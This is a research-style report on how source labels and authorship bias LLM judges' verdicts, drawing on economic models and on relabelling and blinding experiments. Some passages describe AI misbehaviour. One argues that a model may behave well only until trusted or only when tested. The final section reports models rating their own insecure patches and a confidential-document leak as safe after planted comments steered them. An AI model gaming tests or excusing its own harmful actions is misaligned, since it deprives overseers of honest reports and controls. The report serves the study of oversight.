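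When an evaluator with a bias that large holds a blind audition, able applicants still put in high effort and the others stay away. Droege therefore finds that the evaluator should commit to a blind audition whatever the share of able applicants. If half the applicants are able and β is 1.5, the evaluator's expected gain over hiring the substitute is, by Droege's formulas, 0.39 in a blind audition and 0.05 in an informed one. These figures subtract the evaluator's own distaste for hiring women, which an outsider need not do. An evaluator with little bias does better with an informed audition, because it lets him tell able applicants from the rest.

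Luck weakens the case for blind auditions. If low effort produces a good performance more than about 4% of the time, a blind audition no longer keeps the weaker applicants away. Droege considers an evaluator whose bias and applicant pool are equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges. Without luck, that evaluator prefers blind auditions in about 64% of cases. When low effort succeeds 10% of the time, this falls to about 50%, and in another 5% of cases neither kind of audition is worth holding.

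### Why a good record keeps people honest, and why it wears off

Both models concern a single judgment. A track record covers many, and it gives people another reason to behave well, because bad work today can cost them trust tomorrow. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, illustrate this with a game between one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones. In terms of a firm and its customers, with the firm's payoff first, the payoffs are:

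| | Customer trusts | Customer is wary |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works hard | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the firm does better by cutting corners whatever the customer does, so the customer is wary and each gets 1 point. Now suppose the game continues, everyone can see what the firm did, and customers never trust it again after it cuts corners once. By cutting corners, the firm then gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round. The firm should work hard if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one, or if there is at least a 50% chance of a next round.

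By the same arithmetic, good behaviour is only limited evidence that a source will keep behaving well. A firm that values each round at 90% of the one before stands to lose 9 points if customers stop trusting it. It would work hard on ordinary jobs but cheat on one where cheating gained it 10. A source may likewise behave well until others trust it with something worth more than its reputation. *Harvesting Ratings* examines a commercial version, in which even low-quality firms can earn good ratings by temporarily charging low prices, then profit from the inflated reputation.

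In practice, customers get only a noisy sign of what the firm did. A reputation can still form if they think the firm might be a type that always works hard. An ordinary firm that is patient enough can then profit by imitating that type. Cripps and colleagues cite a result by Fudenberg and Levine that the firm's average payoff, calculated at the start, gets arbitrarily close to 2 as the firm becomes more patient. If customers knew the firm was ordinary, noise would keep its average payoff lower. For example, if hard work produces a good sign 90% of the time and cutting corners does so 20% of the time, a patient firm can average at most about 1.86.

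Cripps and colleagues prove that such a reputation cannot last. If customers were certain that the firm would work hard this round whatever its type, the result would teach them nothing about its type. A bad result would not hurt the firm's reputation, so the firm would have no reason to work hard. An ordinary firm must therefore cut corners some of the time, and in the long run its results reveal that it is ordinary. This holds only when monitoring is imperfect, since under perfect monitoring a single lapse would expose the firm, which would give it a reason never to lapse. A sequel, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), covers private reputations.

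A long record also makes each new result matter less. *Career-concerns* models, such as the one in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), treat an outcome as the sum of ability, the effect of effort and noise. The observer sees only the total, so the agent can use effort to look more able. If ability never changes and varies as much as the noise does, the first result moves the observer's estimate by half of any surprise, but the twentieth moves it by only 1/21. An established agent therefore risks little by slacking once. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing uncertainty about the agent, such as the possibility that a firm's type can change.

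Another way to renew a source's incentive to be careful is to withhold part of its history. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, Ekmekci (2011) considers a seller whose customers see only a rating, announced by a central body that sees all past results. Ekmekci shows that a suitable rating system can sustain a reputation indefinitely, unlike letting customers see everything. A rating based on the last 50 audits helps show why, since the next audit always counts for a fiftieth of it. An overseer who wants to keep a source careful may therefore prefer a shorter record than one who wants to estimate its error rate.

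The record must also reflect the quality of the work. *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) models an analyst whose report passes through a chain of later reviewers. How strongly any later record motivates the analyst depends on how much the analyst's effort improves the first report and how well the record distinguishes a correct first report from a mistaken one. If reviewers simply repeat the report, the record can't distinguish the two. The same problem arises when an overseer accepts everything from A, because A's record improves whatever A sends. Verdicts from blind judges or independent audits make the record a better measure of quality.

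Raters respond to incentives too. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) found that feedback scores in an online marketplace had risen sharply, and attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to raters applying lower standards. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public.

### How much of this applies to AI

These models are about people and firms. Applying them to AI systems is analysis, not an experimental finding, and the conclusions depend heavily on what takes the place of effort in an AI system.

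In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more common. This can work like an incentive even if the model has no desires. When the score is a judge's verdict, training favours sound outputs only if the judge accepts them more often than flawed ones. A judge that follows the alarm accepts sound outputs 70 percentage points more often. A judge that accepts an output because it comes from A accepts sound and flawed outputs equally often, so its verdicts give training no information about quality. Rejecting everything from a weak checkpoint has the same effect. Taylor and Yildirim's worry about informed review therefore seems to apply to training rewards, except that a model doesn't reduce its effort when the reward stops depending on quality. Its error rate would rise only if something else in training, such as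 a penalty for long outputs, worked against accuracy.

Mild favouritism towards a model may do no harm in training. The outputs being compared often all come from the same model, so a judge that adds half a point to each leaves their order unchanged. Knowing which model produced them does harm when it pushes the judge's scores so far up or down that they no longer differ.

A blind judge can still reward the wrong thing. Bichler and Gopal model authors who divide their effort between substance and presentation. In their model, a journal improves on automated validation only if its reward for presentation relative to substance stays below a threshold. That threshold falls as presentation becomes easier, if competition for resources stays the same. A promise to disregard presentation is therefore more valuable when polish is easier, though it makes selection less accurate. Polished prose is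 very easy for a language model to produce. By the same reasoning, a judge who overvalues fluent prose would push training towards fluency at the expense of accuracy, and hiding the model's name would not prevent this.

The assumption that an evaluator can't commit to a standard looks much weaker for AI, because a developer can write an acceptance rule into a program and not change it. In the example with two writers, this would make it possible to achieve the loss of 0.143, which is lower than the loss under blind judging. But an LLM judge that knows the source may not apply the rule as instructed, especially if it has an identity bias. In that case, the surest remedy is to withhold the name. Droege offers a reading of the audition model that fits this case well, in which unbiased managers choose the form of the audition and a biased evaluator does the hiring.

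Reputation carries over less well to AI models because it works through the threat of future loss, which a checkpoint may not face. If its weights are fixed, a bad verdict won't make it more careful later, and the developer simply replaces it. Track records still help the developer choose which checkpoints to keep, but that choice can only remove faults that have already been found, not deter new ones. Reputation theory would, however, closely fit a model that can work out that verdicts have consequences and acts accordingly. The theory predicts that such a model may behave well only until it is trusted. A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave well just for the test.

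The theory fits the developer much better than the checkpoint, because the developer outlasts its models, profits when customers accept them, and decides how much to spend on testing. If outside overseers go easy on models from a respected developer, they weaken its incentive to keep testing, much as an informed evaluator weakens an able agent's incentive to work. They could avoid this by judging each model without seeing its name and adding the verdict to the developer's record afterwards.

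A developer could also earn a good record with one version of a model and then serve a cheaper version under the same name. Overseers can guard against this by tying each record to an exact version, but then every new release starts with no record, and overseers have to decide how much its predecessors' good results should count.

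## Experiments that change the label and keep the output

Before telling an LLM judge which model wrote an output, a developer needs to know how much the name will change the verdict. In the example with two checkpoints, the overseer did better without knowing the source if it mistook more than one in eight of B's outputs for A's. Whether real judges are that easily swayed has to be measured. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which a judge scores the same text several times while the experimenter changes only the stated source.

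Keeping the text fixed separates the label's effect from the text's quality. If a Claude model gives higher scores to Claude's essays than to Gemini's, the essays may be better. But if its score for a single essay rises when the prompt attributes the essay to Claude, the quality of the essay can't be the reason. LLM judges often give different scores to the same prompt, so experimenters usually repeat each condition and compare averages. They also need a score for the same text with no label, because a gap between two labels doesn't show whether one raised the score or the other lowered it.

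### "Your own" and "another language model"

Chae and colleagues kept the content fixed and also removed differences in writing style. They gave ten LLMs a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style, and asked each model 30 times to pick the 20 most useful for writing one story. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story would have a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (how much the chosen elements depend on one another). All the sentences came from the same pool, so no judge could recognise its own phrasing. The models' selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

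The judges first rated every selection blind. For each judge, Chae and colleagues then formed 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model that had received nearly the same blind score. The judge rated each selection again under both labels, three times each. The average scores were:

| Who really made the selection | Labeled "your own selection" | Labeled "another language model" |
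|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. The label shifted scores on all four criteria in the same direction. It had the most effect on dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53), and the least on coherence (0.29), which is probably the easiest of the four to check because it depends on whether the constraints contradict one another.

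Compared with the blind scores, the label "your own" raised the average judge's scores by about 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28, so nearly two-thirds of the gap was a penalty on work attributed to other models. All ten judges gave higher scores under "your own" than under "another language model". Six both raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under either label than under none.

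Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which a model outside the panel had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal "your own" raised its overall rating by 0.20 on a 10-point scale and its novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility rating by 0.12, so the judges were not just being generous to themselves. The effect on the overall rating was about 2% of the scale's range, much smaller than the 7% for the story constraints. Perhaps a full proposal gives a judge more information than a list of 20 sentences, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

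*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports another small effect. Models rated the same text about 0.10 points more reliable, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the prompt attributed it to them instead of to another source. In a separate task, the models saw an earlier answer containing an error they could find for themselves. They corrected the answer in all of some 2,100 cases, whichever label it carried, but the errors may have been too easy for a label to matter.

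### A changed filename

Popov used four documents of his own that had never been online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer on Cournot's model of competition and part of a popular book. He gave each document six filenames: one neutral, two with human names and three with model names. Three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) graded the writing from 0 to 10. He ran each combination of document, filename and judge 152 times, for a total of 10,944 calls. The service that passed the requests to the models dropped the names of uploaded files, so Popov put the filename in the text of the prompt.

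The average effects were small. GPT graded files with model names 0.09 points lower than files with the neutral filename and "Sergey", and Gemini graded them 0.20 lower, while Claude graded them 0.12 higher. The judges did not consistently favour their own names. Gemini gave files with its own name 0.05 points more than files with its rivals' names, while GPT gave its own 0.04 less and Claude 0.10 less.

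Claude's figure of −0.10, however, is the average of four very different results:

| Document graded by Claude | Claude's name compared with rivals' names | Rivals' names compared with no name |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Book | −0.56 | +0.52 |
| Chess overview | −0.49 | +0.77 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | −0.07 |
| Average | −0.10 | +0.28 |

Claude's name changed the grade by an average of 0.47 points in absolute terms, nearly five times the net figure. Gains and losses cancel in the average, but someone who submits a single document gets the full gain or loss. Gemini's grades show the same pattern for human names. "Chen" scored only 0.05 points below "Sergey" overall, but it gained 0.24 on the exam answer and lost 0.35 on the book.

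Testing more documents would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't shrink the shift on any one document. A developer who looks only at the average when auditing a judge could therefore conclude that names barely affect its grades, even when they regularly shift the grades of individual documents. Shifts that look small on a 10-point scale can still matter. All the grades in the experiment fell between 2.5 and 6.8, and Claude's averages for its highest- and lowest-graded documents were only 1.9 points apart. Changing the label on a single document moved Claude's average grade for it by as much as 0.85, which could easily put it ahead of another document or over a pass mark.

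Four documents are too few to show how common this is, so Popov had the three model families write 90 more texts and collected another 25,920 grades. He then divided the variance due to labels into a part that was the same for every text and a part that changed from text to text. The constant part was 64% for GPT and 63% for Gemini, but only 18% for Claude, so most of the variance due to labels for Claude would not show up in an average. All three judges did, on average, grade texts 0.11 to 0.13 points higher under human names than under model names.

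The label's effect also depended on how the document reached the judge. In a side test with the exam answer, putting "Claude" in the filename raised Claude's grade by 0.69 points when the request went through the original service. It made no difference when another Claude model passed on the text, and it lowered the grade by 0.28 points when the judge opened an uploaded file. The test covered only one document and one judge, but it suggests that developers should test a judge in the exact setup they will use.

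### The names of real models

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* reports larger effects. Saraf and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. The three models then judged all thirty posts with no model names, with the true names and with two sets of false names. They voted for the best post for each title and rated each post separately.

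Gemini voted for its own posts 45% of the time without names, 11% with the true names, and 51% when the same posts carried Claude's name. Claude voted for its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% under its own name, 54% under ChatGPT's and 18% under Gemini's. The names on the competing posts changed too, which may explain some of each shift.

The results for the first set of false names are better explained by each name's reputation than by self-preference. Saraf and colleagues say the judges favoured posts they believed to be their own, but Gemini favoured posts less when they carried its name, and Claude favoured its own posts more under ChatGPT's name than under no name. Overall, posts did better under Claude's name and worse under Gemini's, whichever model had written them. The same names changed the separate ratings by at most 12 percentage points, mostly on informativeness and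 hardly at all on conciseness. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used only ten titles and gave no confidence intervals.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tried an even simpler label. They put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of 4,500 answers to benchmark questions and had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, score them from 1 to 10. "GPT-2:" lowered the average score by 0.38 points, while "GPT-4:" raised it by only 0.01. One possible reason is that the answers came from capable models such as DeepSeek-V3, and the judge already scored them as a capable model's work without the label. A note that most reviewers had disliked the answer had a much larger effect than either name and lowered the score by 1.56 points.

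Xu and colleagues also looked at what such cues do inside a judge. Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which the next layer works from. The researchers recorded the hidden states for an answer with and without a cue and subtracted one from the other. For each type of cue, the differences lay mostly along a few directions. In Llama, five directions accounted for 83% to 89% of the variation in these differences for each of the five cue types they analysed this way.

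Xu and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the score. Adding the typical difference to the hidden state of an answer without the cue changed its score much as the cue itself would have. Subtracting it from the hidden state of an answer with the cue moved the score back towards the original. Random changes of the same size had between a sixth and an eleventh of the effect. The tests covered cues such as reviewers' opinions, missing citations and claims about editing, and the researchers report no such test for model names. If names work the same way, a developer with access to the judge's hidden states could detect a name's influence and partly cancel it.

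### Two summaries from the same model

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) judge which of two summaries of the same document was better. The same LLM wrote both summaries, but the labels attributed one to an LLM and the other to a traditional method that copies sentences from the document. The summaries were very close in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

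When the judges gave a direct verdict without labels, they chose each summary about half the time. Adding labels moved between 29% and 51% of their verdicts towards the summary marked as an LLM's. Tapwal and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to have the judge consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The shifts were larger with this method, at 55 to 71 percentage points, but judges using it had called most pairs ties when blind, so many more of their verdicts could shift. With labels, they chose the supposed LLM summary 66% to 92% of the time, compared with 75% to 100% for judges giving a direct verdict.

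The other remedy worked much better. Each judge first wrote notes on both summaries with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, and finally ranked them. The labels now moved at most 1% of verdicts towards the supposed LLM summary, and the judges called more than 80% of the pairs ties, much as the people had.

Writing notes first also made judges less likely to change their verdicts. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels and then revealed the true ones, judges that had given a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that had written notes first. This is relevant to staged disclosure, although the first verdict there would be blind rather than based on a false label.

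Some of the results don't fit the idea that the judges were responding to what the labels said. Swapping the labels should then have reversed the preference, but all five judges still chose the first summary at least 75% of the time when giving a direct verdict. Badges with no real information also moved four of the five judges towards the first summary, by 18 to 49 percentage points. The mere presence of labels, or the position of the summaries, may explain part of the effect. Labels seem able to decide a close comparison, but when the two labelled summaries were identical, the judges still called a tie about 98% of the time.

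### Why some effects are so much larger than others

The table gives shifts in scores as a share of the scale's range and shifts in choices in percentage points.

| Experiment | Label | What the judge gave | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saraf and colleagues | Model names | Vote for the best of three posts | Up to 50 points |
| Tapwal and colleagues | LLM or traditional method | Choice between two similar summaries | 29 to 51 points |
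| Saraf and colleagues | Model names | Rating | Up to 12% |
| Chae and colleagues, stories | Own or another's | Rating | 7% |
| Xu and colleagues | "GPT-2:" or nothing | Rating | 4% |
| Chae and colleagues, proposals | Own or another's | Rating | 2% |
| *Labels, Sources and Routes* | Own or another's | Rating | 2% |
| Popov | Filename | Rating | 1% to 2% on average, up to 8.5% for one document |

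Much of the difference comes from whether the judge chose between outputs or scored them. Suppose the difference between a judge's ratings of two summaries is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A label that adds 0.43 points to one summary, the size of the effect on story constraints, raises its chance of winning from 50% to 92%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same label would raise the chance only to 59%. A label can therefore change scores only slightly and still decide nearly every choice between close outputs. Saraf and colleagues saw both effects with the same posts, names and judges. This matters for developers who train models on pairwise choices, since two outputs from similar checkpoints are often close.

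Real names can also affect judgments more than "your own" and "another language model" because they carry reputations. That can't be the whole explanation, since Popov used real names and found small average effects. But a filename is weak evidence of authorship, because Claude might only have edited or sent a document labeled "from Claude". Popov's judges also saw one name at a time, whereas voters compare several.

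The judges also come from different generations, and those in the two experiments with the largest effects were small or dated from 2025 or earlier. Among the seven judges that Xu and colleagues tested, unfavourable cues of all kinds lowered an answer's score by an average of 0.94 points with Qwen3-14B but only 0.36 with GPT-4.1. Stronger judges may be steadier, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores still shifted by about half a point or more on three of Popov's four documents. People aren't obviously steadier either, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgments of fallacies more than LLMs' judgments.

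### Bias or a sensible prior?

As the checkpoint example showed, a judge can be right to reach different verdicts on the same text under different names. It is possible to work out how large the difference should be. Suppose the quality of each source's outputs varies around an average that auditors have measured, and that the judge's reading of a text equals its true quality plus some error. If both vary normally, the best estimate of quality is a weighted average:

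best score = *w* × reading + (1 − *w*) × source's average

The weight *w* is the variance in the quality of the source's outputs divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the judge's error. It is close to 1 when the judge reads accurately. Changing the label leaves the reading as it was, so if *w* is the same for both sources, the score should change by

justified shift = (1 − *w*) × difference between the sources' averages

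For example, suppose audits give two models average scores of 6 and 5 out of 10, and the judge should give a weight of 0.8 to its own reading of the output and 0.2 to the model's average. Changing the name should then move the score by 0.2 points. If it moves the score by 0.6, the judge is relying on the name three times as much as it should. If the two models had the same average, a shift of 0.2 would be entirely bias.

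This test would require measuring three things on the same task: how much the label shifts the judge's scores, how much the sources really differ in quality according to an answer key or experts who don't know the source, and how closely the judge's blind scores track that same standard. None of the experiments described here measured all three and compared them. Nor did any of them run the simpler test of whether true labels bring a judge's scores closer to those of the experts.

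Some of their results are nonetheless hard to explain as sensible priors. All ten judges in the story experiment favored selections labeled as their own, but ten models can't all be better than the average of the other nine. When blind, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own selections lower than other models' by 0.67 and 0.90 points, yet both still gave higher scores under the label "your own". Across the ten judges, the preference for their own work when blind correlated at about −0.14 with the size of their reaction to the labels. The sample is small and blind scores measure quality imperfectly, but judges drawing on their own experience should have produced a positive correlation.

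Popov's side test supports the same conclusion. Claude's assessment of how well it writes should not depend on whether the document is pasted as text or uploaded as a file. The uninformative badges in the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues were not based on a track record either.

Other results could well come from judges using the model's name as a prior. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a penalty for the name GPT-2 is at least in the right direction, because GPT-2 is much weaker than the models that wrote the answers. A judge using the name as a prior should rely on it least where it can check the answer itself. The results fit this only loosely, since the penalty was 0.22 points on grade-school arithmetic and 0.49 on graduate-level science, but 0.55 on commonsense questions.

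Xu and colleagues tried to separate bias from a reasonable use of evidence. They had people compare answers with and without notes about reviewers, citations, editing or the author's identity. The notes barely changed people's ratings, so the researchers concluded that the LLM judges' lower scores were due to bias. However, they didn't test model names in this check, and the method assumes that people would respond to a note if it were informative.

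Gemini's harsh treatment of posts under its own name may be less irrational than it looks. Without names, the other two judges gave Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of their votes. Gemini gave them 11% when they carried its name, so the label brought its verdict into line with the other judges'. But a post of about 200 words is short enough to judge from the text, so Gemini should have relied mostly on what it read.

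The summary experiment may offer the best case for a prior. When the same judges compared real LLM summaries with real extractive ones, they chose the LLM's at least 97% of the time. Tapwal and colleagues attribute many of these preferences to differences in quality. If so, a judge has good reason to expect the summary labeled "LLM" to be better, and it goes wrong in the experiment only because the label is false. Any experiment with false labels has this limitation, because it makes a judge that rightly trusts accurate labels look gullible.

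A judge could also pass the test on average and still be wrong about individual documents. In the formula, the justified shift is the same for every document of a given kind, so any variation among such documents is error. In Popov's second study, Claude's reactions to names varied mostly from text to text. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because the texts covered three genres and a source may be better at one than another. To find out how much, an experimenter would need many documents of each kind and a record of how well each source writes that kind.

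## Experiments that remove the name

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* shows that removing models' names can do little to stop them favouring their own answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each model ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers were unnamed and in random order, and the researchers told the judges not to guess who had written them. All eight judges still favoured their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, this preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions.

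Hiding the names did not remove the judges' preference for their own work. The judges may have recognised their work without a name, or they may have preferred it for a reason unrelated to authorship, such as agreeing with its content. A developer would need a different remedy in each case.

### Recognition by style

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) studied the cause using questions with known answers. Five models read passages of about 4,200 words and answered multiple-choice questions about them, giving a short reason for each answer. The same models then acted as judges. Each judge saw the passage, the question and two unlabeled answers, one of them its own, and had to say which was correct. Mahbub and Feng repeated each comparison with the answers in reverse order and dropped any verdict that changed. They kept only pairs with exactly one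 right answer. This let them isolate *harmful self-preference*, in which a judge chooses its own wrong answer over the right one.

All three larger models overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer to be better in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but it was actually better in 66%. In a separate test, the judges had to say which of two answers they had written. When a judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with voting for it, at 0.63.

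A correlation can't show that recognition causes the preference, so Mahbub and Feng tried to disrupt recognition. When they had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, the judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. In a further test with four other judges, Mistral Small rejected its own wrong answer 34% of the time after the change, up from 27%, and the other three improved by about 3 percentage points each. The effect was modest, and three of those four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

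Mahbub and Feng checked in two ways whether the synonyms had simply made the answers worse. The same changes had much less effect on judges comparing answers by two other models, and 30 human annotators, who made a total of 2,500 comparisons, saw no difference in quality. Both checks support recognition as the explanation, though it fits some judges poorly. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the change and 7% after, so lost recognition probably doesn't explain its 7-point improvement.

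Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style by having each judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own words. Harmful self-preference rose, though it should have almost disappeared if style were the whole cause. The judges also got better at identifying their own answers. Without a difference in style, a judge could still tell the answers apart by what they claimed, and it favoured the one it agreed with.

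Style still mattered when it conflicted with agreement. In another test, Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct option with an explanation the judge had written, and the judge's wrong option with one by the rival. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, and the weaker ones became less likely to.

Rewriting an answer cannot stop a judge from agreeing with itself without changing the answer's content. A developer would not want to remove that agreement entirely, because a judge that ignored its own beliefs about what is correct would be useless. Across all pairs with one right answer, including those in which the judge's own answer was right, the synonyms raised accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it for some, including DeepSeek-V3, whose accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 was right in about two-thirds of its pairs, so favouring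 its own answers helped it more often than it hurt.

Rewording an output also changes what the judge evaluates. In a medical summary, replacing "incidence" with "prevalence" would turn a true statement about new cases into a false one about existing cases. Code is safer to restyle because a developer can run it afterwards to check that it still works the same way. Mahbub and Feng had a model rewrite programs in a different style and discarded the 2% that then gave different results. For two Llama judges, the restyling usually reduced harmful self-preference or left it unchanged.

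### How much self-preference is real

Harmful cases are hard to interpret as evidence of favouritism. The judge answered all the questions in them wrongly, so it may be unable to recognise the right answer whoever wrote the wrong one. In the same way, a student who can't solve an exam problem will also do badly at grading other students' solutions to it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a simple control. They first measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a rival's right one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the rival's answer, and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

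self-preference = chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for another model's wrong answer

They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including the one by Mahbub and Feng. The table gives some of the results, with chances as percentages and differences in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
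| Qwen2.5-7B | Mahbub and Feng's reading questions | 30 | 37 | −7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mahbub and Feng's reading questions | 34 | 41 | −8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Mahbub and Feng's reading questions | 35 | 29 | +7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62 | 43 | +19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65 | 42 | +23 |

On the reading questions, the two smaller judges were harder on their own mistakes than on other models'. Llama-4-Scout still showed a self-preference of about 7 points, a fifth of the uncontrolled figure. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was mostly in larger models.

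The control ensures only that both answers are wrong, and one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, coding and general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight judges showed no preference for their own version. Agreement with the answer can't explain the three remaining preferences, because each judge should have agreed with both versions equally. The wording or reasoning must have made the difference, which fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that stronger models respond more to their own style.

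Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the blind part of their experiment on story constraints. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points out of 7, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. Most of that came from two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores, and the estimate fell to 0.003 points without them.

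Self-preference varied around that average, with a standard deviation of about half a point across judges when the analysis let it differ between them. The task also gave the judges few clues about which model had produced an output, and they apparently did not use the patterns that let a classifier identify the models. Blinding may work much better on such a task than on essays or research summaries, where each model's style is visible.

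The strongest evidence on the other side comes from tasks that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code would pass particular tests and whether a text obeyed instructions such as "no commas". They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was about 20 on code. On the instructions, most judges' ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two were significantly above 1.

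GPT-5's ratio is large partly because GPT-5 is an accurate judge. It judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and the ratio divides by that small rate. The ratio could also be high without favouritism, because GPT-5 may misread a problem in the same way when judging the code as when writing it. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for problem difficulty, but that does not rule out a misreading peculiar to one model. A better test would compare GPT-5's verdict on its own code with its verdict on another model's code that contains the same mistake.

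The same doubt applies to the medical rankings. They had no answer key, so the researchers compared each judge with the other judges. A model that recommends a drug and then gives the top ranks to answers recommending the same drug will appear to favour itself, even if it would have ranked another model's identical recommendation just as high. Part of the 1.22 positions also arises because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes other models' answers down. If every judge moved its own answer up by 1.07 positions, the measure would give 1.22.

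A wrong verdict does a developer the same damage whether it comes from favouritism or a shared mistake, but the remedies differ. Hiding or disguising the source can help only with favouritism. Fixing a shared mistake requires a judge that doesn't make it, usually a different model. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. If the judge is too weak for the question, as in most of the cases Roytburg and colleagues examined, changing the author of the wrong answer won't help, and the developer needs a better judge.

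### The judge's own turn in a conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as its own. An output in one of the model's own turns therefore has a source label even if no sentence mentions its author. This matters for coding agents, which often write a change to a program and then answer a question about whether the change is safe or correct.

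In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested how ten models rated actions in three arrangements. In the first, the model saw the action in a fresh conversation, as part of the user's message. In the second, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same response. In most of the tests, each model rated actions it had generated. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the second and third arrangements than in the first, although not every model did so on every task.

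Khullar and colleagues could check the ratings for one set of tasks, in which the models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software problems and tests showed which patches worked. They used the *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random ratings and 1 for perfect separation.

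| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| After its own previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the same response | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The separation got worse because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. If all ratings had risen equally, a developer could have corrected for this by raising the pass mark.

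In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led the models to write insecure patches. In one setup, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was its own earlier output as when it appeared in a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Rating changes in the opposite direction were between a fifth and a tenth as common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

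Telling the model who had written the patch affected its ratings much less than the conversation did. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in a fresh conversation and said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or did not say who had written it. For a given model, the average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. Still, as a share of the scale, these differences are about as large as the label effects in Chae and colleagues' experiment.

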